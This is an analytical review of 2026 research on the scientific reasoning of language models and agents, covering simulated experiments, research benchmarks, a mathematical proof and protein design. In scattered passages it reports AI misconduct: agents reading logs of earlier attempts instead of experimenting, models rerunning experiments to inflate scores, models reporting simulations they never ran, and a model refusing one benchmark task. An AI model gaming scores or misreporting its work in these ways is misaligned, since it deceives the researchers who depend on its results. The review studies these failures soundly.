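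Switching off the object-sensitive heads in Gemma made its answers much less like people's. Switching off the relation-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off random ones. The models therefore represent abstract relations, but how closely their answers match people's depends more on specific content. However, the object-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, so switching them off may remove information that later heads use. The random heads come from all layers, so comparing against them does not control for this.

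These results don't establish that people use the same mechanism. Nobody can switch off the corresponding parts of a person's brain, and a model trained on human writing could learn to reproduce human mistakes in some other way. The resemblance was also weaker in the most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%), which shared fewer of people's errors.

Irrelevant details cause people to make mistakes too, and people can reason. Such mistakes therefore do not prove that a system is not reasoning, as is commonly inferred, even if the mechanisms in people and models turn out to differ. A system can represent an abstract relation and still base its answer on a familiar detail, so "reasoning or pattern matching" is often a false choice. It is more useful to ask when each kind of information determines the answer, and whether the system can correct itself when the familiar pattern is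 misleading.

### Deliberate methods and institutions

The best objection to treating human and language-model reasoning as alike is that people can do more than answer from a first impression. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that someone who gets the painting problem wrong can reconsider and see the mistake. People can also draw diagrams and work through calculations on paper. But Studdiford and Lupyan know of no evidence that training in such methods improves everyday reasoning of the kind they tested.

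The objection is stronger because scientists check each other's work. Wason's students worked alone, but a scientist with a favorite theory has rivals who want to refute it and referees who can prompt further tests, as one did for the study of altered binding sites. A research community can correct a mistaken guess even if the person who made it keeps looking for confirmation. Comparing a model with an individual student therefore sets a much lower standard than comparing it with science.

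Models can also use deliberate methods, so the objection does not completely separate them from people. Step-by-step reasoning restored explaining away, and the instructions developed for people helped reasoning models find number rules. Researchers prompted the method in both cases, but most people also learn such methods from others. On the machine task, Samiei and colleagues found that GPT-5 adjusted how many objects it combined as it narrowed down the possibilities, without instructions to do so.

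## Language model agents running simulated experiments

Most tests in the rule games were short questions with a "yes" or "no" answer. A chemist, by contrast, has to choose among instruments, interpret messy results and keep track of them over dozens of steps. Researchers now give such tasks to *language model agents*, which are language models that repeatedly call tools and read the results. Most of the experiments are simulated, so the researchers know the right answer and can record every step the agent takes.

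### What agents did with their results

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight domains. In four domains, the agent mainly had to carry out a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. A fifth, planning the synthesis of a molecule, required more strategy. In the other three, the agent had to infer which metal ions were in a solution, which molecule produced a set of spectra, or how a network of resistors was wired. In the ion task, it could add reagents, look for colored solids and hold a sample in a flame, but the amount of sample was limited.

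The researchers tested GPT-4o (from 2024), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, each with two simple programs for running the loop. The best combinations of model and program came close to the maximum score on some guided procedures, but even the best scored below 60% on the broadest versions of the ion and spectra tasks.

To find out what predicted success, the researchers estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability from its answers to separate questions about each domain. In a statistical analysis of the agents' results, estimated reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the choice of loop program for 1.5%. The 41.4% refers to the reasoning estimate, although the paper's abstract attributes it to the model as a whole. That estimate rests on 20 to 25 reasoning questions per domain and only three models. The 1.5% covers only two simple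 programs, so it is weak evidence about more elaborate systems, such as teams of agents that check one another.

A language model labeled the steps in 626 reasoning traces from the agents as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments. It also linked related steps, such as a result and the judgment it informed. The researchers then searched the resulting diagrams of linked steps for patterns.

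| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| At least one result that the agent never used | 68% |
| At least one hypothesis that the agent never tested | 53% |
| No belief ever updated | 71% |
| A belief revised after contrary evidence | 26% |
| Several independent tests of the same hypothesis | 7% |

In one run, Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule from its spectra. It proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated the spectrum. The simulation contained a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from three. Sonnet wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, on the grounds that simulations can be wrong. A simulation can misplace a signal, but the six hydrogens follow from the molecule's structure. In another run, a tool gave Sonnet a list of 20 candidate structures that included the correct one, but Sonnet kept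 guessing without using the list.

### What counts as ignored evidence

The 68% is the share of tasks in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* Every tool result counted as evidence, even a list of files, so the share can be high even if agents use most results. For example, if an agent makes 20 tool calls and has a 5% chance of not using each result, about 64% of its runs will contain at least one unused result.

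The rate was higher for routine procedures (82%), where agents did best, than for tasks that required hypotheses (60%). It was also higher for Sonnet 4.5 (81%), the most successful model, than for GPT-OSS-120B (35%). Sonnet tended to make more tool calls, so this measure probably reflects how much an agent does as well as how carefully it reasons. A trace with no updates isn't necessarily a bad sign, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise.

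Revision after contrary evidence appeared in 41% of Sonnet's traces, 21% of GPT-4o's and 13% of GPT-OSS-120B's. If these figures are right, the most successful model was also the most likely to revise, which fits poorly with the paper's claim that the structure of reasoning is much the same across models. But the figures are uncertain, because the paper's appendix elsewhere gives only 4% for Sonnet and 1% for GPT-4o.

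The loop programs may have caused some of the failures. When a conversation grew too long for the model, they cut earlier tool results to 100 characters, so an agent may have ignored evidence because it could no longer read it. Ríos-García and colleagues also measured the agents against an ideal of scientific practice, not against traces from human chemists. Human chemists might not meet that ideal either, since most of Wason's students never tested a set of numbers that conflicted with their first rule.

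In another experiment, which did not depend on labels, the researchers replayed part of an earlier run and let the agent continue from there. On routine tasks, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve results. On the ion, spectra and synthesis tasks, replaying a successful run helped only when the replay was nearly complete. Replaying most of a failed run on the ion and spectra tasks lowered the success rate to 12% or less. The agents seem to have had trouble abandoning the mistaken reasoning in the replayed run, although they may also have had little sample left for new tests.

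### Choosing five experiments

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) mainly tests whether agents choose informative experiments. In each of 200 simulated reactions, a catalyst turns a starting material, the substrate, into a product by one of 20 possible mechanisms. The agent receives the list of mechanisms and chooses the initial amounts of substrate, catalyst and product for five experiments. After each experiment, a separate program reports how well every mechanism fits all the data so far. The agent succeeds if the true mechanism fits best at the end.

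| Method | Success after five experiments |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% |
| Space-filling design | 46.5% |
| Bayesian optimization | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% |

The space-filling design and Bayesian optimization are not very demanding baselines. The space-filling design spreads its five experiments as widely as possible without using the results. Bayesian optimization uses the results to estimate which conditions will leave the least uncertainty about the mechanism, but it needs two experiments to get started, so it can adapt only the remaining three. It also has no information about how the mechanisms work. A method that could simulate the candidate mechanisms before choosing each experiment did better than every agent.

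In one reaction, the leading candidates included two kinds of mechanism. In the first kind, the catalyst must already hold one substrate molecule before it can bind a second and release product. In the second, the catalyst switches itself into an active form and then converts substrate molecules one at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed starving the reaction of substrate by starting with 0.15 units each of substrate and catalyst. To see why this helps, suppose that every catalyst molecule holds on tightly to the first substrate molecule it meets:

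| Starting amounts | Substrate available to react if the catalyst must already hold one molecule | Substrate available to react if the catalyst activates itself |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 substrate, 0.15 catalyst | 4.85 | 5.00 |
| 0.15 substrate, 0.15 catalyst | 0 | 0.15 |

The two mechanisms could yield nearly the same amount of product when substrate is plentiful, but when it is scarce, only one yields any. Because real binding is reversible, the reaction would slow down rather than stop, but the contrast would remain. The experiment can therefore tell the two mechanisms apart, and the same kind of experiment would settle the hospital example. The agent also stated in advance what result to expect under each mechanism.

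Mistral Large 3 was given nearly the same candidate hypotheses for the same reaction. It correctly noted that two of them differ in whether the catalyst's activation is reversible. It then proposed adding product to see whether the catalyst would "reset," but product takes no part in the activation step, so the experiment would not reveal this difference.

This was a common pattern among the weaker models. Language models graded the traces on four steps: tracking which mechanisms still fit, explaining how they differ, designing an experiment to separate them, and predicting its results. All ten agents, including GPT-4o, scored near the maximum for tracking. Their scores varied much more for design and prediction. Agents that scored higher on these two steps tended to identify more mechanisms (rank correlations of 0.92 for design and 0.74 for prediction). With only ten agents, these correlations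 do not show that better designs caused the higher success rates.

### Why the two studies disagree

The strongest agent in the reaction study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is newer than any model in the 25,000-run study. Both studies tested GPT-4o, which did no better than Bayesian optimization on the reactions. But newer models cannot fully explain the difference in results, because Gemini 2.5 Pro came second on the reactions and is older than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Differences between the tasks matter at least as much.

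An agent with an unknown molecule has to think of the right structure before it can test it. The reaction agents started with a complete list of candidate mechanisms, so they could not overlook the true one. They also didn't have to interpret any measurements, because the fitting program turned the data into a likelihood for each mechanism, and an agent could update its beliefs by reading which mechanisms fit best. The program also drew the final conclusion, so an agent that misread every result would still succeed if its five experiments happened to be informative. A mistake like Sonnet's with the ester would not have counted against it.

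Success may not have required reasoning about the mechanisms either. The researchers repeated the test with two agents but hid the mechanism descriptions, leaving only the labels M1 to M20 and their scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success fell from 57.5% to 44.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely changed, from 61.0% to 60.5%. Without the descriptions, an agent cannot design a substrate-starvation test to separate two particular mechanisms. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have switched to another good strategy, since it tried a wider range of conditions, or it may have relied all along on a general sense of which conditions are informative for catalysts.

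Kuroki and colleagues told nine of the models to work through the four steps explicitly. The models wrote more specific predictions, and every model's average prediction score rose. But changes in their success rates at identifying mechanisms ranged from a fall of 5.5 percentage points to a gain of 4.5, and none was clearly different from zero.

### Calculating how far to change a belief

The reaction agents received likelihoods from a program. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether models can do more of this work themselves. In their fictional laboratory, a protein belongs to one of eight invented classes. The model receives the starting probability of each class, a full description of how the classes behave in six possible experiments, and the results so far. Bayes' rule then gives the correct new probabilities:

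p_k(θ) ∝ p(y_k | θ, ξ_k) · p_{k−1}(θ)

Here θ is a class, ξ_k is the latest experiment and y_k is its result. The update multiplies each class's old probability by how likely the result is under that class, then rescales the products to add up to 1. The same rule raised a button's chance of being biased from 25% to 37.5% in the earlier game.

The researchers measured the error of a model's answer q against the correct answer p with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

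Σ_θ p(θ) ln(p(θ)/q(θ))

Suppose the correct probabilities for two classes are 90% and 10%. A model that gives 60% and 40% has an error of 0.23. A model that gives 99.9% and 0.1% has a larger error, 0.37, even though its probability for the more likely class is closer to the correct one. Its error is larger because it nearly rules out a hypothesis that has a 10% chance of being true.

Without a reasoning trace, all five models tested ended up giving the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal reasoner did. With a trace, the three newer models were almost exact, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal reasoner. In a harder version, the likelihoods have no simple formula and must be estimated by simulation. Models recognized the need for simulation without a hint, but when they could not run code, some reported results from simulations they had never performed. When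 Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the ideal.

So agents in the 25,000-run study ignored evidence even though language models can do the calculation needed to update on it. But models in the fictional laboratory are told to update after every result and are given everything they need to compute the update. An agent looking at an unexpected spectrum has to notice that the result bears on its hypothesis and judge for itself how likely the result would be if the hypothesis were true. A version of Twenty Questions came closer to the agent's task, because the models supplied their own likelihoods. With reasoning, the best model's beliefs stayed mostly consistent with those likelihoods for up to ten questions.

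The models were much less consistent across separate chats. When the researchers asked about related events in different chats, the models' probabilities usually contradicted one another in more than half of the scenarios. For example, a model might give a 60% chance to an event and a 50% chance to its opposite. Someone who bought bets on both at those prices would pay 1.10 for a certain return of 1. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro made such errors in 10% of scenarios and Gemma in one of 30. An agent that splits a long project across many chats would therefore benefit from a written record of its beliefs.

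*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes a record of this kind, built for agents that study why compounds prefer certain crystal structures. Without it, an agent based on GPT-5.5 spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests and none on explicitly updating its beliefs, so newer models evidently do not always write out such updates unprompted. With the record, the agent had to give each hypothesis a probability and could change it only in response to new evidence. It could declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. One plausible textbook explanation started at 0.50 and was refuted after falling to 0.14.

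However, every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested its favorites severely enough. The comparison with the ordinary agent also uses only three runs of each. The record shows why the agent changed a probability, but the agent still decides how much weight to give each piece of evidence.

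### Worlds with invented laws

Agents could draw on textbooks for reaction mechanisms and on a list of classes for the fictional proteins. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, gave agents neither kind of help. At ARIA, a British research funding agency, they built a system called Albert to explore five simulated worlds: chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five laws, which differ from Earth's, so textbook knowledge can be misleading. One agent proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiments, for up to 24 hours.

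With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five laws of the chemistry world and all but one of the relationships in the causal world. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal relationship but only two of the chemistry laws. In each of the other three worlds, neither model found more than three of the five laws, and some laws were not found by any model tested. Scores rose sharply for models released in the six months before the report.

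These results count against the view that a language model can only restate rules it has read. The strength of this evidence is hard to judge because outsiders cannot tell how far the laws are from familiar ones. ARIA keeps the laws secret so that future models cannot train on them. ARIA also raises the concern that worlds designed with help from models may be easier for models to solve.

The scoring is also generous. Each score comes from the best of three runs, so a system that solves a world half the time will solve it at least once 87.5% of the time. The scoring also doesn't penalize false laws, so a model that finds three real laws and invents two more scores the same as one that finds only the three. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, until the researchers blocked access.

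A second task required agents to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible alloy with few experiments. Letting them write code did not reliably improve their scores. Some wrote short scripts to analyze their results, while others built huge searches that ran out of time. Code had helped Gemini 2.5 Pro with the fictional proteins because that problem determined what to calculate, whereas the alloy agents had to decide this for themselves.

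### Right results with a wrong explanation

A scoring system that ignores false claims will miss an agent that gets a correct result but explains it incorrectly. Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for such cases with a simulated light detector embedded in ice. When a fast particle passes, the detector records when individual photons arrive. The agent had to find out whether these arrival times can distinguish muons from electrons. A muon's first light arrives in a sharp burst, while an electron's light is more spread out, so one good measure is the share of photons that arrive within one nanosecond of the first. At a distance of 10 meters, this share was 37% for muons and 17% for electrons.

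Three of the five agents that received no hints also looked at early light, but they counted the photons in roughly the first quarter of each event's own duration. Two invented events show how this can go wrong:

| | Arrival times (nanoseconds) | Within 1 nanosecond | Within the first quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp start | 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 8, 14, 20 | 57% | 57% |
| Gradual start, one late photon | 0, 0.5, 3, 4, 6, 8, 40 | 29% | 86% |

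The late photon stretches the second event to 40 nanoseconds, so its first quarter lasts 10 nanoseconds and includes nearly all the photons. In the simulation, electrons produced many more photons than muons, including a few very late ones. At 10 meters, the agents' measure separated the particles well, at 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. The agents explained that electrons have the sharper start, but in fact muons do. At 25 meters, the measure was 51% for both. None of the three agents calculated the share of photons arriving within a fixed time, which would have revealed the mistake.

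The measure is a shortcut, like the lettering on the COVID-19 X-rays, but it comes with a physical explanation that could persuade a reader to trust it at distances where it fails.

Eulig found a correct result with a wrong mechanism in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 3 of 8 runs with two other models. The paper's conference abstract gives 4 of 8 for those two models. The difference probably comes from one run that the full paper counts as an ordinary failure, because even the agent's own data did not support its result.

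Five other agents received a false hint that electrons have the larger share of early photons. All five tested the hint and rejected it. One of them then chose a different measure, but did not scrutinize its own explanation for that choice as carefully as it had the hint. It claimed that a muon's light naturally spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although the agent's own data showed a spread of less than 7.

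The study covers one physics problem, with five runs for each version of the instructions, so the rates could be quite different in other settings. It does suggest an easy way to catch overly broad claims by applying an agent's general claim to conditions the agent did not test. This check doesn't require anyone to interpret the agent's reasoning.

### Grading a reasoning trace

Most of the other findings about how agents reason depend on traces that language models graded. Sonnet 4.5 labeled the traces in the 25,000-run study, including its own. Three experts reviewed 25 of the labeled traces and agreed with 95.7% of the labels. However, they appear to have judged only the labels and links Sonnet produced, while the 68% figure depends on missing links. Sonnet was instructed to omit a link whenever it was uncertain. It also processed about 20 messages at a time, so it could miss a link between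 a result and a much later conclusion. Both limitations would make evidence look unused when the agent had used it.

Kuroki and colleagues used two models as graders and excluded the scores that a model gave its own traces. Two researchers with chemistry expertise graded 60 of the traces. Their rankings of the agents agreed closely with the model graders' rankings for prediction (correlations of 0.86 and 0.92) but less consistently for experiment design (0.58 and 0.82). The model graders did not see how informative each experiment was, so they could give a high score to a persuasive plan for a poor experiment.

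A trace may not show the computation behind the answer, which would be a problem even for a perfect grader. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried a 1, but researchers found no sign that it had. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, quoted by Science News, compares a reasoning model to someone exercising with a trainer on the phone. The trainer hears sounds of effort but can't tell whether the person did any crunches. Kambhampati and others have found that a model can write correct steps and then give a wrong answer, and that models trained on nonsensical steps can still answer correctly.

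This weakens both the conclusion that agents use evidence and the conclusion that they ignore it. An agent might use a result without writing that it did, and the graders would then count the evidence as unused. It might also write a convincing update that doesn't affect what it does next, as may have happened when predictions improved but success rates did not change.

Agents leave better evidence than a model that only answers questions, because they act. Severely limiting the reaction's substrate distinguishes the two kinds of mechanism, however Gemini 3.1 Pro came to propose it, and researchers can use a simulator to measure how much such an experiment reveals.

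Researchers can also test whether a result influenced an agent by changing the result. They could replay Sonnet's run up to the point where it compared the two spectra, then change the measured signal from three hydrogens to six so that it matches the ester. Over many replays, Sonnet should submit the ester more often with the altered signal than with the original. If it submits the ester equally often with both, the hydrogen count made no difference to its answer, even though Sonnet had written that the count ruled the ester out.

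## Language models doing open-ended research

In the simulated experiments, researchers could check an agent's conclusions against a known answer, which real research lacks. A language model may succeed at real research because it chose its experiments well, wrote better code, or made more attempts. How much a success shows about the model's reasoning depends on which of these explanations the study rules out.

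### Choosing experiments without writing code

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) aims to measure only how well models choose and interpret experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn built eight open-ended tasks from AI research, which they keep secret so that future models can't train on them. In an example they published but did not use, the model must select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages.

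The model being tested acts as the Researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate agent, the Coder, writes the program, runs it and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher gains nothing from being a better programmer. One monitor rejects descriptions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. Another sends back reports in which the Coder interprets results or suggests next steps. Each run gets 40 hours on one graphics processor. The Researcher sees its score on one set of data, but its final score comes from a set it never sees.

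Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who directed the same Coder under the same limits and without help from AI. The best expert attempt on each task became the baseline. To compare a model with it, the researchers take the final score of whichever run did worse and calculate

efficiency = expert's computing time to reach that score / model's computing time to reach it

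If the model needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40, its efficiency is 40/20 = 2. If the expert needed 10 hours to match the model's final score after 40 hours, the model's efficiency is 10/40 = 0.25.

| Researcher | Efficiency | Final result (0 = weak starting solution, 1 = best expert) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
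| Best expert attempt | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, but its final results were only 14% better on this scale. The 95% interval for its efficiency runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because efficiency varies widely between tasks. The model also refused one of the eight tasks. The efficiency estimate is partly indirect, since the researchers compared Opus 5.5 with Opus 5.0 and then converted the result into human terms. The baseline is demanding, though, because it compares a model's average over six runs with the best human attempt.

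Using a separate Coder did not seem to distort the results. Opus 4.8 had an efficiency of 0.84 with the Coder and about the same, 0.80, when it did its own coding.

Each experiment is an intervention on a training process, and a researcher that can predict the effect doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments, given the earlier results from the same run. Repeating the previous score gives an error of 0.61, and chance variation alone accounts for at least 0.21. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures. Their predictions evidently reflect some information about which changes help, though they may have learned it from published results on similar changes.

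TasteVal does not show that models have new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model check 540 of the models' final submissions against the literature, and none contained an entirely new component. The experts' submissions didn't either, and 72% of them combined existing components largely as published. Choosing and combining known methods well was enough for both the models and the experts within 40 hours of computing.

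The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The experts also usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment.

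TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem. Anthropic tested a related kind of judgment with *TASTE*, in which models predict which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. Models did worse than human researchers on its 92 pairs. However, a reply to a reader's question confirms that the researchers agreed no better than chance before they discussed their ratings and had the chance to adjust them. The benchmark therefore measures a preference that researchers reached together, which may not predict whether a project would succeed.

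### When no score guides the work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

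*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot study from the previous round in which GPT-6 Astra misread its own experiment. Astra tested other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented this as a key finding about the models' abilities. Repeating those runs with a higher limit would have shown whether the models were weak or the test was badly designed.

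TasteVal's Researchers receive a score after each submission, so they can see whether a first attempt was good enough. In 43% of runs, Fable 5.1 still improved its solution in the last ten hours of computing. A model that keeps improving its solution when it has a score may stop early when it has to judge for itself whether the work is finished.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found this pattern over a longer period. They gave agents based on Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 for model use to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' own authors then reviewed the results as conference submissions and rejected both, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

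The agents completed all the engineering without help and proposed hypotheses much like the researchers' own. They then rejected those hypotheses using small datasets they had hand-picked or generated. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems the researchers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

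Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the work. They may also have favored their own approach. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) found that 6,749 scientists rating AI-generated ideas favored those resembling their own. That bias should have helped here, because the agents' initial ideas resembled the reviewers' own.

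*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Fable set a record by starting with smaller images. Two other models considered the same idea but didn't try it, and most of their gains came from shortening the training schedule.

A noisy score doesn't solve the problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method. The test compared their results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. After adjusting for training speed, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gains and Fable none.

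Both models then repeated nearly identical runs and kept the best scores. If a useless method's score has a standard deviation of 1 point across runs, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The transcripts show that both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Since the models understood the statistics, the failure was at least partly one of honesty.

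The paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still fell short of its results. A model that recalled the right idea could still fail to make it work.

### A proof that nobody had written

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four partners at that distance. Each pair involves two points, so there are about two pairs per point. If the spacing is 1/5, points five steps apart along a row or column are one unit apart. So are points three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edge now has 12 partners, which makes about six pairs per point. With a spacing of 1/65, there are about 18 pairs per point.

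Larger and finer grids keep raising this number, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that for every fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1 + δ) once n is large enough. Disproving this requires showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that had been open for 80 years, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). Because the problem was still open, the model could not have recited a known solution. It may have drawn on familiar techniques, as mathematicians do, but it had to combine them into a new and valid argument.

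A proof is easier to evaluate than most of the reasoning in an experimental study. A reader can check whether each step follows from earlier ones, and the result stands however the model found it, even if its reasoning trace misdescribes its internal computation. Experimental data can fit several explanations, as in the hospital table, so checking the steps is not enough. The researcher must also judge whether the equipment worked and whether a difference is larger than the noise, and new data can overturn the conclusion.

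A reliable check also makes failed attempts harmless. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 300 attempts, and a checker can discard the failures. Keeping the best of 300 noisy experiments would make a useless method look good. Success in mathematics is therefore strong evidence that models can produce new deductions, but weaker evidence that they can draw sound conclusions from experiments.

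### Proteins that a laboratory tested

Protein design falls between these cases, because a laboratory can test a design even when nobody can prove in advance that it will work. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, about an earlier specialized model, cautions that computer tests of such models often have limited value because better scores may not make a model more useful in practice.

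In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose GPT-6 models had used reasoning and code to design proteins intended to bind to chosen targets, a task usually done by specialized protein models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

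These predictions about physical objects were correct, and the laboratory results did not depend on how persuasively the model explained its designs. But specialized models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so GPT-6.2 cannot take sole credit for the success. To estimate its contribution, researchers would need to run the same specialized models without its designs and compare the success rates.

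An 11% success rate is useful when a laboratory can test many candidates. If the designs succeed independently, a batch of 20 has a 90% chance of including at least one that binds. The rate is weaker evidence that the model understands binding, since the model could have adapted patterns from known proteins. Researchers could ask it to name the residues that hold each target, then replace those residues in some copies of the designed protein and different residues in control copies. If the model's explanation is right, replacing the named residues should weaken binding much more than replacing the others.

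### Whether the gap is growing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks." A verifiable task has a quick and reliable test of success. Their main evidence is the two rejected papers, which come from a study that all three helped write.

Other evidence suggests a gap between solving set problems and doing open-ended research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell below the target on 25 research challenges that required agents to devise their own experiments and measures of success. Performance on ordinary benchmarks can also be a poor guide to open-ended work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark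 index, but Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own tasks and Fable averaged 82%.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories shared and reviewed one another's studies for twelve weeks. The agents reliably found errors when they ran the code, but produced few new ideas. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected mistakes in their own findings before publication. *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes the agents' research as rigorous but still in need of human guidance.

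Whether a task is verifiable or open-ended doesn't explain every result. The models did badly at inventing training methods, even though the methods could be scored. The solution to the unit distance problem could be checked, but finding it required a new argument. Tasks that are easy to grade can still require ideas that tuning known methods will not produce.

There is less evidence that the gap is growing. Showing that would require measuring both kinds of performance over time, and open-ended performance is improving too. Epoch's top average rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, although the two rounds may not be fully comparable. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and describes the model's original academic research as interesting and useful. Such examples show what a model can do at its best,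 but not how often it succeeds.

TasteVal makes a more direct comparison on four tasks, for which Jaffe and Sherburn removed the visible score and told the Researcher only that a hidden one existed. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both roughly halved, though with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The newer model was about 8 times as efficient as the older one with the score and about 9 times without it, so there is no sign that the gap between them widened. The human experts worked only with the visible score, so it is unknown how much efficiency they would have lost without it.
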